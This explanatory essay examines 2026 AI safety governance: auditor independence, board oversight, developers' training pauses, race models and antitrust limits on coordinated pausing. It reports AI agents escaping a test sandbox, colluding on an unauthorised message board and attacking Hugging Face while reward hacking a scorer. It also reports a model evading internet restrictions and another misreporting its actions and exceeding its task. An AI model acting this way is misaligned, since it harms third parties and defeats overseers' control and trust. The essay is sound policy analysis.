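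OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also says assessors may ask to speak to staff it has not already approved. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says the assessors get deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

Even with full access, outside reviewers can have too much material to check. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, says six people can't audit a frontier laboratory because they will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. Outside researchers had a similar problem at OpenAI after its AI agents broke out of a cybersecurity test in July and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Three researchers spent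 six days on site investigating. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work one of the three described as often wrong or overconfident.

### Who pays the auditor

Unlike the investigators, who had a clear incident to explain, an auditor with a general brief has to decide what counts as good enough, and no agreed standard exists. Avani Desai runs Schellman, a company that sells such assessments, so she has an interest in the matter. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could meet the same commitment with audits of vastly different rigour. She wants assessors to disclose their business ties and state what they left out.

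A more familiar difficulty is that auditors may misreport what they find when the company they check pays them. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. These auditors tended to report readings just under the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had others recheck some of the readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories began to pollute less.

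The experiment changed several things together, so it does not isolate the effect of payment. A second inspector can also remeasure a chimney's emissions and get a comparable number, but it is much harder to get comparable measurements of an AI model's danger. Still, the lesson probably carries over, and it is mainly that companies should not choose their own inspectors. American banks pay fees that fund many of their federal examiners, but no bank can hire a more lenient examiner or withhold the fee.

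Anthropic seems to accept the point. It pays Accenture itself because it considers the work urgent, but says the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. More than 100 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter the same day calling for evaluators to have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture seems not to meet that standard. It has had a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

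METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026 and takes no money from AI companies or their executives. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, nonetheless questions its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR also needs access from the companies, and it admits in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that relying on good relations with them affected its judgment calls. For example, it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and sometimes refrained from making unflattering claims. Few auditors are that candid, but one with guaranteed access would not have needed to make those allowances.

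### What directors can do with a report

Even if the board committee reads an accurate report on the break-in test, its members may not understand it. A computer scientist chairs OpenAI's committee, but Anthropic's outside directors in May came from business and government.

A director need not be able to run the test, but she does need to know what the engineers tried, what they would do with another month, and whether any of them disagreed with the conclusion. A summary that only rates the model "High" and the safeguards "adequate" leaves out all of this. Audit committees of listed companies deal with a similar problem by meeting their accountants without managers in the room, and American companies must disclose whether the committee includes a financial expert. The White House Accord has no equivalent of either practice.

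Some decisions also have to be made too quickly for any committee to take part. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, holds OpenAI's non-profit foundation responsible for how the company handled the Hugging Face attack. The agents took more than 17,000 actions over one weekend, and employees had to decide how to supervise them, what to do when they discovered the agents cooperating to escape, and how soon to resume work with the same models. Directors who meet every month or two could have influenced these choices only by setting rules beforehand, such as requiring testing to stop after any escape until the committee agrees to restart it.

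### A body whose rulings bind the company

None of the auditors and evaluators described so far can order a company to do anything. Meta's Oversight Board can, though its subject is content moderation rather than AI safety. Meta launched the board in 2019 and funds it through an irrevocable trust. The board makes binding rulings on whether Meta must take down or restore particular posts on Facebook and Instagram. It also makes broader recommendations, which Meta doesn't have to follow but must answer publicly.

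In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, Yoshino and Lemos (2026), two of the Board's members, propose a similar body for frontier developers, with guaranteed funding, fixed terms and published reasons for each decision. They report that the Board has issued more than 200 decisions and that Meta has adopted about 75 percent of the Board's 300 or more recommendations, in whole or in part. That percentage is the Board's own count, and adopting part of a recommendation can change very little.

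Meta loses little by obeying the Oversight Board, because a single post is worth almost nothing to it. It still makes larger decisions itself. In January 2025 it announced that it would end its American fact-checking programme and loosen its rules on hate speech, and the Board could only complain afterwards that Meta had acted hastily. Blocking a frontier model could cost its developer billions of dollars, so few companies would give outsiders that power. The Board also normally has 90 days to decide a case, whereas the model in the example goes on sale on Monday.

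A company might agree to something much narrower, such as letting an outside body rule on whether it has completed the tests its own framework requires. The body's members could decide that in a day without weighing the model's benefits against its dangers. The company would know in advance roughly how much time it could lose to an adverse ruling, which is four weeks in the example.

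## What developers have delayed or withheld for safety

Few developers would let outsiders block a model, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta held back some of their own work in 2026. Most delays of known length lasted weeks. OpenAI's began after an accident in July.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, including one it used only in-house, on problems so hard that some may be impossible. The AI agents (copies of a model that work through a task on their own) escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. The attack peaked between July 11 and 13, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, contacted the company because it was worried about the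 safety of its own data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until July 20.

At OpenAI's request, METR and Redwood Research studied the agents' behaviour and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged some 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents could already produce answers to the test and were mainly trying to learn how to trick the automatic scorer into accepting them. Early reports had said the agents were trying to steal the answers. Researchers call this kind of trick reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the developers never intended. OpenAI found that its agents behaved worst when a task might be impossible and they had a lot of time to work on it.

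The outside study covered only July 7th to 13th, the period OpenAI asked about, although the activity that led to the attack began in May. It therefore can't explain why OpenAI missed the early signs or took another week to recognise its own agents. OpenAI has conceded some of those signs could have prompted it to act sooner. METR wants independent researchers to lead or closely review investigations of the worst incidents, and to be able to rerun the models, interview staff and examine training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR had already documented 44 cases of agents at the major developers acting against their users' intentions.

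The public mostly learns of such incidents from the companies themselves. Fortune (2026) reported in September that another group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page and that OpenAI had not disclosed it. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

### OpenAI's two training pauses

On July 20th OpenAI shut down a service it used for training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks. On August 7th OpenAI said it would slow development of a coming model called Astra until it had the right safeguards, as its own framework requires, and it had told the White House about the delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).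 OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18th, attributes the slowdown to the attack and to early evidence that Astra might be at the Critical level for cybersecurity. Astra had taken no part in the attack.

OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28th, and some smaller experiments for longer, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The company released GPT-6 Astra on September 3rd but limited the model's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

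In the meantime, OpenAI had cut its riskier training work off from the internet and expanded automated monitoring of model behavior. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. That cost continues as long as the monitoring does, so it could eventually exceed the cost of a two-week pause.

The new safeguards partly failed on September 20th, 23 days after the large run restarted. A model in training was trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog when it got past the internet restrictions and consulted an outside chatbot. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But an automatic shutdown did not work, which confused the staff, and the run continued for about two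 and a half hours.

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning and the internal use of its frontier models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It set teams of agents to try to break out of the research environment, fixed the flaws they found and resumed on October 1st. It announced this three weeks later, on October 23rd.

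Noticing a problem in 15 minutes instead of a week is a great improvement, but OpenAI had judged its safeguards good enough in August and had to stop again within a month. The October judgment was also OpenAI's own. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood, which had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year, said they had not verified the repairs to those weaknesses.

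Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023, took the August pause as a good sign. She argues that pacing (slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up) should mean that a developer takes enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, whether by choice or because it has to, rather than delaying for a fixed period. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) casts doubt on whether companies under market pressure will allow themselves that much time. By Toner's standard, the August pause was probably too short, because the shutdown system was not ready.

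### The model OpenAI did not release

On September 28th OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In tests, the model was less truthful than its predecessor about what it had done and tended to go beyond its authorised task without asking (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

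This is the case most like the four-week example, because OpenAI gave up a launch over a test result. The loss seems to have been modest, though. OpenAI had released two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the week before, and said more would follow soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on November 17th, so customers expecting a new Astra model in October waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer, depending on when in October OpenAI would have released it.

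Jain also said that OpenAI wants the models it uses internally to be safe but sets "an extremely high bar" for those it ships to users. A model that falls short of that bar can still be acceptable for internal work, so the decision did not necessarily end OpenAI's own use of GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic's longest delay was to its Mythos model. It held the model back from February to June, and Amodei later wrote that this had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a commentary critical of the company. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. It then halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security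 efforts* (August 2026).

On November 30th, 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced further steps. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a complete halt to AI development as neither feasible nor desirable, but argues that developers must slow down enough to stay safe. Parekh (2026) lists what Anthropic is doing in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*.

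The largest step is Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text and other data. Anthropic is using the time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. It is also moving more than 100 technical staff, including some of the most senior people who make its models more capable, to safety and security work. Amodei says that no incident caused the delay and that it could last longer.

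Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The wait is meant to give people time to study a new model before researchers use it to build its successor. A 14-day wait should slow Anthropic's research only slightly, since its researchers can keep using the previous model in the meantime.

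Safety and security work is exempt from the wait, and Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides what counts as safety work. The boundary is hard to draw because some research makes a model both safer and more useful, for instance by making it follow instructions more reliably.

Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. It had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 three weeks earlier, so customers already had its newest models.

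Tech Trenches also complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can check when pretraining starts. But Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its registration statement of October 26th, where a false statement would expose it to lawsuits. METR's staff inside Anthropic may also be able to confirm the start date. It would be harder to establish that Anthropic delayed for safety and would otherwise have been ready in November.

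Meta delayed a model in its Muse series over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026). Zuckerberg mentioned the delay while implying that the whole industry did not need to slow down. He presumably saw the delay as evidence that a company can decide for itself when to wait.

### Who made the decisions

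No public evidence shows that a board ordered any of these delays or reviewed one before it took effect.

| What the company held back | For how long | Who announced it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models, summer | Two weeks, and until August 28th for the largest run | The company |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models, September | 11 days | The company |
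| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Indefinitely | The head of safety systems |
| Anthropic: Mythos | February to June | The chief executive, afterwards |
| Anthropic: outside cybersecurity evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks | The company |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | The company in its registration statement, then the chief executive |
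| Anthropic: use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days | The chief executive |
| Anthropic: general release of new frontier models | Until it detects misuse better | The chief executive |
| Meta: a Muse model | Unclear | The chief executive |

OpenAI's directors had the means to take part. The company gave the Safety and Security Committee its power over releases and said in September 2024 that company leaders would brief the committee on tests of major models, as Peters reported at the time. The committee may well have heard about GPT-6.1 Astra before September 28th, but OpenAI did not mention the board when it announced the summer training pause or the restart.

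Companies rarely publish what directors discuss, so boards may have done more than outsiders know. Board involvement would hardly matter at Meta, since Zuckerberg can replace directors who disagree with him, but it matters more at OpenAI and Anthropic. If managers alone decided to wait, they can stop waiting without persuading anyone else, and directors who never saw the original reasons will be poorly placed to object.

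### What the delays cost

The delays were evidently manageable for the companies, which kept releasing models in the same months. According to Actualno, OpenAI and Anthropic both say they intend to slow their work but not stop it. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, before the two November models. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18th, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

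The delays still had downsides for the developers. OpenAI says its security work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Amodei calls six weeks very substantial when the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is also nearly as long as a typical model stays at the top of Epoch's index. The full effect of Anthropic's pretraining delay will be clear only when its next model comes out later than it otherwise would have.

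Anthropic's share price is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. It rose by between 5 and 8 percent on the day of Amodei's essay, depending on when the reports measured it. But MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at that day's close, so funds that track them had to buy the shares regardless of the delay. Investors had also bought the newly listed shares after the registration statement disclosed the delay. That suggests they tolerated it, but the company was growing fast, so their purchases don't show that they supported its safety policy.

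A much longer delay would be riskier commercially. If the length of tasks that models can finish doubles every 3.6 months, as METR's recent figures suggest, it grows by about 30 percent in six weeks and about tenfold in a year. A company that stopped for a year, as in Gan's model, could return with a product that few customers wanted. None of these companies had to keep waiting while a rival moved far ahead, either. If Google moved far ahead of OpenAI and Anthropic in December, Anthropic could still start pretraining in January as planned, but it would find it much harder to extend the delay.

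### Anthropic's conditional promise to pause

Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to stop training any model that reached a certain level of capability unless it could be certain the model was safe, according to Semafor. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with a more flexible policy, under which it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

Semafor reports that an executive told TIME one-sided commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The argument has some force, because if a careful developer stops and a careless one carries on, the world still gets the dangerous model, and the careful developer has less money and influence to make it safer. A member of Anthropic's board also defended the change in writing, arguing against a rule that would tie the company "to the mast". The public record therefore includes a director's position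 on loosening the promise, but not on any of the delays.

The physicist Max Tegmark, who campaigns for AI regulation, blames the companies for the race they now cite as their reason. According to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, he told Axios that they had stalled regulation for years, and that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. This is a little unfair to Amodei, who publicly opposed a 2025 attempt to stop states from regulating AI and now wants a federal law.

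In practice, the condition will rarely be met, because leads at the frontier usually last weeks. Anthropic would also judge for itself whether its lead was significant. In a close race, when developers are most tempted to cut corners, it would have no obligation to stop.

Anthropic delayed pretraining this autumn even though it had no clear lead over its rivals, which is more than the February policy seems to require. According to thezvi, the company sometimes makes a real sacrifice to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced into a choice in ways that outsiders can't easily see. Rivals and governments could have planned around a firm promise to pause, but they learn of a voluntary delay only when Anthropic chooses to announce it.

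## Why rivalry limits what one company can hold back

Anthropic will not promise to pause unless it has a significant lead, so its choice depends on what its rivals do. This can leave everyone worse off. In a hypothetical case, two companies each have a model ready to sell but have not finished the same four-week safety test. Each must choose what to do without knowing the other's choice. The table shows what each outcome is worth to a company, counting both its profits and its own share of the danger.

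| | Rival delays | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Company delays | 3 for each | 0 for the company, 4 for the rival |
| Company releases | 4 for the company, 0 for the rival | 1 for each |

Whatever its rival does, a company gets 1 more by releasing than by delaying. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival delays, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival releases. So both release and get 1 each, though they would have got 3 each if both had delayed. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises don't solve it, because even a company that fully believes its rival will delay does best by releasing.

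Suppose instead that releasing alone is worth only 2, perhaps because customers distrust a company that skipped a test its rival is finishing. A company now prefers to delay if its rival delays, for 3 instead of 2, but it still prefers to release if its rival releases. If p is the chance that the rival delays, delaying is worth 3p on average and releasing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so delaying is better whenever p is above one half. Economists call this an assurance game. A trustworthy report that the rival was delaying would persuade a company to delay too. In the prisoner's dilemma, the company would release despite such a report, because releasing alone is worth 4.

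Developers also face this choice again with every model, so a company can punish a rival that releases early by refusing to wait next time. With the numbers in the table, that threat can keep both companies waiting if each round matters at least a third as much to them as the one before. But the threat works only if companies can see what their rivals are doing and no single release gives a lead that the others can never close.

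### Which game the developers are playing

Developers talk as if they were in an assurance game. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). Altman has said he agrees about pacing. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma would have reason to say the same things, since it gains most when its rivals wait.

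Anthropic's statements to investors before its listing are useful evidence, because investors can sue a company that misleads them. Its registration statement warns that its safety measures may make its models improve more slowly than those of rivals with fewer limits, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. More than 80 percent of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, and if it released nothing for six months, it would have no models that new. It would still have to pay suppliers the money it has committed for chips and servers since late 2025, at least $417 billion, however its business does. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) also reports a warning that training pauses could delay revenue and leave Anthropic behind its competitors.

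Companies tend to overstate the dangers in IPO filings because investors rarely sue over a risk that was exaggerated. David Hsu of the Wharton School, quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, sees a deeper problem in Anthropic asking investors to fund a race while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

In 2026 the companies were more cautious than either game predicts. Even in the assurance game, a company should release when its rival does, but OpenAI and Anthropic both held back work while competitors carried on. So being a few weeks behind must hurt them less than the table assumes, or they must fear an accident more. Such delays look more like an assurance game than a prisoner's dilemma, and good information about rivals could probably lengthen them.

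A pause of a year looks more like the prisoner's dilemma. A company that kept going alone would take most of the new revenue, and if AI is speeding up AI research, its lead would grow every month. Nobody has tested this. The 2023 open letter asked every developer to stop training its most powerful models for six months, and none did. Felstead's explanation, that none could be confident the others would follow, would apply to both games.

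### What makes a race more dangerous

The two-company table leaves out how many rivals there are, how much each minds losing and how close the race is. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman included all three in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI, and only the winner's AI matters. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so taking more precautions lowers a team's chance of winning.

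The winner's AI is safe with probability s. If it is unsafe, every team gets a payoff of 0. If it is safe, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, where e measures the teams' hostility. A team doesn't mind who wins when e is 0, and considers a rival's victory as bad as an unsafe AI when e is 1. Amodei's fear of authoritarian governments building powerful AI first would correspond to a high e.

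How much care the teams take depends on what they know (any result above 1 counts as 1):

- If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses s = μ/(ne).
- If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = c/(1 + (n − 1)e).
- If every team knows every capability, the leader chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team.

The last formula comes from comparing the runner-up's two options. If the leader wins with safety level s, the runner-up gets s(1 − e) on average, where e is the hostility between them. If the runner-up instead cuts its own safety to just below s − Δ, where Δ is the leader's lead, it overtakes the leader and gets about s − Δ. Overtaking is the better option whenever s is above Δ/e, so Δ/e is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. With a lead of 0.1 and a hostility of 1, that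 level is 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 90 percent.

The formulas give these average chances of disaster when μ is 2, which means that capability can vary twice as much as safety.

| What teams know | Two teams, hostility 1 | Five teams, hostility 1 | Five teams, hostility 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 45% |

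More teams and more hostility usually make disaster more likely. But when hostility is very low and teams know only their own capability, an extra team can slightly reduce the danger, because the best of three teams is likely to have more capability to spare for safety than the best of two.

In the model, teams take the most care when they know nothing about anyone's capability. Once they know who is ahead, a team that is slightly behind has a reason to take risks to catch up, and the leader has to cut its own safety to stay in front. Whether it is worse for teams to know everyone's capability or only their own depends on the model's other settings.

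Information helps in the assurance game because a company needs to know whether its rival has stopped, while the harm in *Racing to the Precipice* comes from knowing how strong the rival is. An outside evaluator could confirm that a company has paused training without revealing how good its unreleased model is. At present, rivals get the more dangerous kind of information. They learn from test scores within days how close they are to each other, but have little way of checking whether anyone is waiting.

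The model is bleaker than the real race in some ways. It assumes that a single winner takes everything, whereas the top AI model on Epoch's index usually changes within weeks. It also assumes that all safety work slows a team down, although some of it makes an AI system more reliable and easier to sell.

Later research narrows the conclusion. In *To Regulate or Not* (2020), The Anh Han and colleagues modelled companies that copy whichever strategy is doing well. When one company can achieve dominance quickly, those that ignore safety tend to win, and regulation may be necessary. But a company's interests conflict with society's only under some combinations of risk and timing. In a long race, society can even gain, under some conditions, from encouraging companies to take more risk. Whether a law would help therefore depends partly on how close developers are to AI that would settle the race,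 and developers disagree about that.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, is more practical. It names five conditions that help companies cooperate, and each corresponds to something in the two-company game. Trust raises the chance a company gives to its rival's waiting. The other four change the payoffs:

- A larger shared benefit from caution raises the 3 that each gets when both delay.
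- Less exposure to loss raises the 0 for a company that waits alone.
- A smaller advantage from cheating lowers the 4.
- A larger shared harm from a reckless race lowers the 1.

### Competing on safety

Amodei hopes to change those payoffs through what he calls a race to the top, in which a company's good practices make its rivals want to match them. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, Amodei writes, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists can have a similar effect, and rivals can copy any safety technique that Anthropic publishes. If engineers and customers avoid careless developers, a developer gains less by releasing early.

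Some practices have spread in roughly this way. Anthropic published its safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Altman promised to match Anthropic's embedded evaluators within days. But the terms OpenAI then agreed with its assessors were much narrower, and all of these measures cost far less than a long delay. A rival gains a recruiting advantage by copying a safety policy, but could lose most of its revenue from new models if it copied a six-month pause. Amodei, who gave the account of hiring, also has an interest in the strategy's success.

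The main objection is that a company has to be near the front to have this influence, and staying there speeds up everyone else. Amodei admits this tension and says the approach still works for a company that isn't leading, but less powerfully. Felstead points out another difficulty, which is that if each developer thinks itself more careful than its competitors, each can conclude that it should keep going.

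Anthropic's plans for its own research make the objection harder to answer. Recursive self-improvement is the development Amodei most wants to slow, but Mowshowitz reads the registration statement as making it the core of the business plan and as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. On the other hand, Anthropic held back a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022, partly to avoid starting a race, and OpenAI's release of ChatGPT started one that November anyway. Anthropic lost an early lead by waiting, and the delay seems to have gained the world a few months at most.

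A race to the top seems able to spread safeguards that take little time or money, but not long delays, because a developer can copy such safeguards and keep competing.

### Two plans for slowing down together

Amodei's September 2026 plan has three steps. First, frontier developers admit embedded evaluators. Second, frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei says the steps need not happen strictly in order and that some may be much harder than others.

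The first step would provide the missing assurance, because evaluators could report whether a company had really slowed down. It would not by itself lower the reward for racing ahead, but the second step could if governments enforced the limits. Amodei thinks regulating every American frontier developer would be the most effective method because it would also cover those unwilling to cooperate.

An older plan, from Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* (2023), would have developers test each frontier model for dangerous capabilities and stop work only if a model failed. That model's developer would stop training and releasing it and similar models, restrict access to similar models already in use, and stop publishing related research. Other developers would hear of the failure and do the same. Everyone would resume once researchers had studied the problem and models met agreed safety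 thresholds.

Suppose the power-company test shows that a model lets unskilled people cut off a city's electricity. Under this plan, either the company or a shared auditor would tell rivals. The competitor three weeks from release would then also have to stop if its model were similar enough. That would remove much of the penalty for reporting a bad result, because the reporting company would no longer fall behind.

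But the leading company would have less reason to test thoroughly, since a failed test would stop its most valuable work. A company that had fallen behind would be tempted to exaggerate a danger so that the leader had to wait. An outside tester could reduce both problems. Alaga and Schuett also say that participating developers should not publish the weights of frontier models, since they could not recall published weights during a pause.

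Alaga and Schuett leave two difficult definitions open: how dangerous a result must be to trigger a pause, and how similar another model must be for the pause to cover it. In a survey of 51 experts that they cite, 93 percent said developers should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities, but agreeing on that principle is easier than setting a threshold for "sufficiently dangerous."

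### Why rivals may not simply agree

Even if developers settled those definitions, signing the agreement could break the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits against the harm. But they condemn a few kinds outright, whatever the justification, including agreements to limit output. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hold back their next models until spring, a court might treat that like an agreement between two steelmakers to make less steel.

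Felstead finds that the legal danger varies a lot across the four versions of coordinated pausing that Alaga and Schuett describe.

| Version | How it works | Danger under American competition law |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Joint agreement | Developers promise one another to pause | High, because a court may condemn it outright |
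| Shared auditor | Each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor | Lower, but one company's failed test still cuts another's output |
| Legal duty | A statute requires the pause | Little, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

The features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, notification and checks, would also prove there was an agreement.

Safety may be a poor defence even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that it had banned competitive bidding because low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court called this argument an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient towards an AI pause, because most of the people at risk are not buyers or sellers. But a company's lawyers would still have to warn of years of litigation and damages of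 three times the loss. State attorneys general could sue even if the federal government approved of the pause.

European law is at least as explicit. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements that restrict competition, including those that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". Fines can reach 10 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. An agreement can be exempt if it improves production or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, imposes no unnecessary restrictions and leaves real competition in place. Companies normally judge for themselves whether an agreement qualifies, although the European Commission can give informal guidance on new questions.

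Two of the Commission's decisions suggest how it might view an AI pause. In 1999 it allowed the makers of most of Europe's washing machines to agree to stop producing the least efficient models, partly because the environmental benefit to society far exceeded the extra cost to buyers. In 2021 it fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. (Daimler had reported the cartel and paid nothing.) An AI pause would resemble both agreements, since it would set a minimum standard for safety, as the washing-machine makers did for efficiency, and limit capability, as the carmakers limited exhaust cleaning.

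### Exemptions and what officials have said

American companies have some ways to get permission for agreements with rivals. The Justice Department will review a planned agreement and state whether it currently intends to sue, but its answer doesn't bind courts, states or private plaintiffs. A statute on joint research spares registered ventures from triple damages, but it is more useful for joint safety tests than for agreements to stop work. The Defense Production Act gives competitors a defence in antitrust cases when they act under a voluntary agreement that the government has approved for national defence. Medical suppliers used it to coordinate deliveries during the Covid-19 pandemic. Congress wrote the act mainly to increase production, so using it to slow production would be hard to justify.

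Amodei asked in September for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a broader exemption that AI companies had rached with Congress and regulators, which would let them coordinate a slowdown. The difference matters because companies can already talk about a lot. OpenAI's top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and needed no waiver for those talks, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Several experts noted that American authorities have long accepted the sharing of cybersecurity information.

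Lehane is probably right about exchanging test methods or warning a rival about an attack, but that judgment doesn't extend to agreements on when to train or release a model. Legal uncertainty may also discourage harmless cooperation. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) worries that fear of an investigation could deter even joint safety testing. In 2026, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which share enforcement of competition law, opened a public inquiry into new guidance on collaboration between competitors. Several respondents asked the agencies to protect safety work at AI developers.

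The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has shown little sympathy for an antitrust exemption. Days after Amodei's essay appeared, he said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption, because the regulation could keep new competitors out. He said this was his personal view and did not name Anthropic. Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) reports that in August he had called competition between model developers "pretty ferocious" and cited their near-weekly releases as a sign of health. Someone who wants pacing would see such frequent releases as part of the problem.

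Ferguson is also a vice chair of the White House's new AI task force (Baker Botts, *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026), so developers are unlikely to get a federal waiver soon.

### The charge that pacing would be a cartel

Some critics think the safety argument is cover for a cartel. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* makes the fullest case. It argues that a coordinated slowdown would let the leading companies cut their spending without fear that a competitor would overtake them. It adds that new rules would burden start-ups more than established firms, and could weaken the cheap downloadable models that compete with Claude and ChatGPT.

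The article compares the plan to American railways, which lobbied for published rates so that no member of their cartel could secretly undercut the others. Embedded evaluators would make cheating just as visible. The comparison is good up to a point, since a safety pause and a price cartel need the same kind of checking. The article also cites the National Recovery Administration of the 1930s, under which the government let industries write their own codes of competition.

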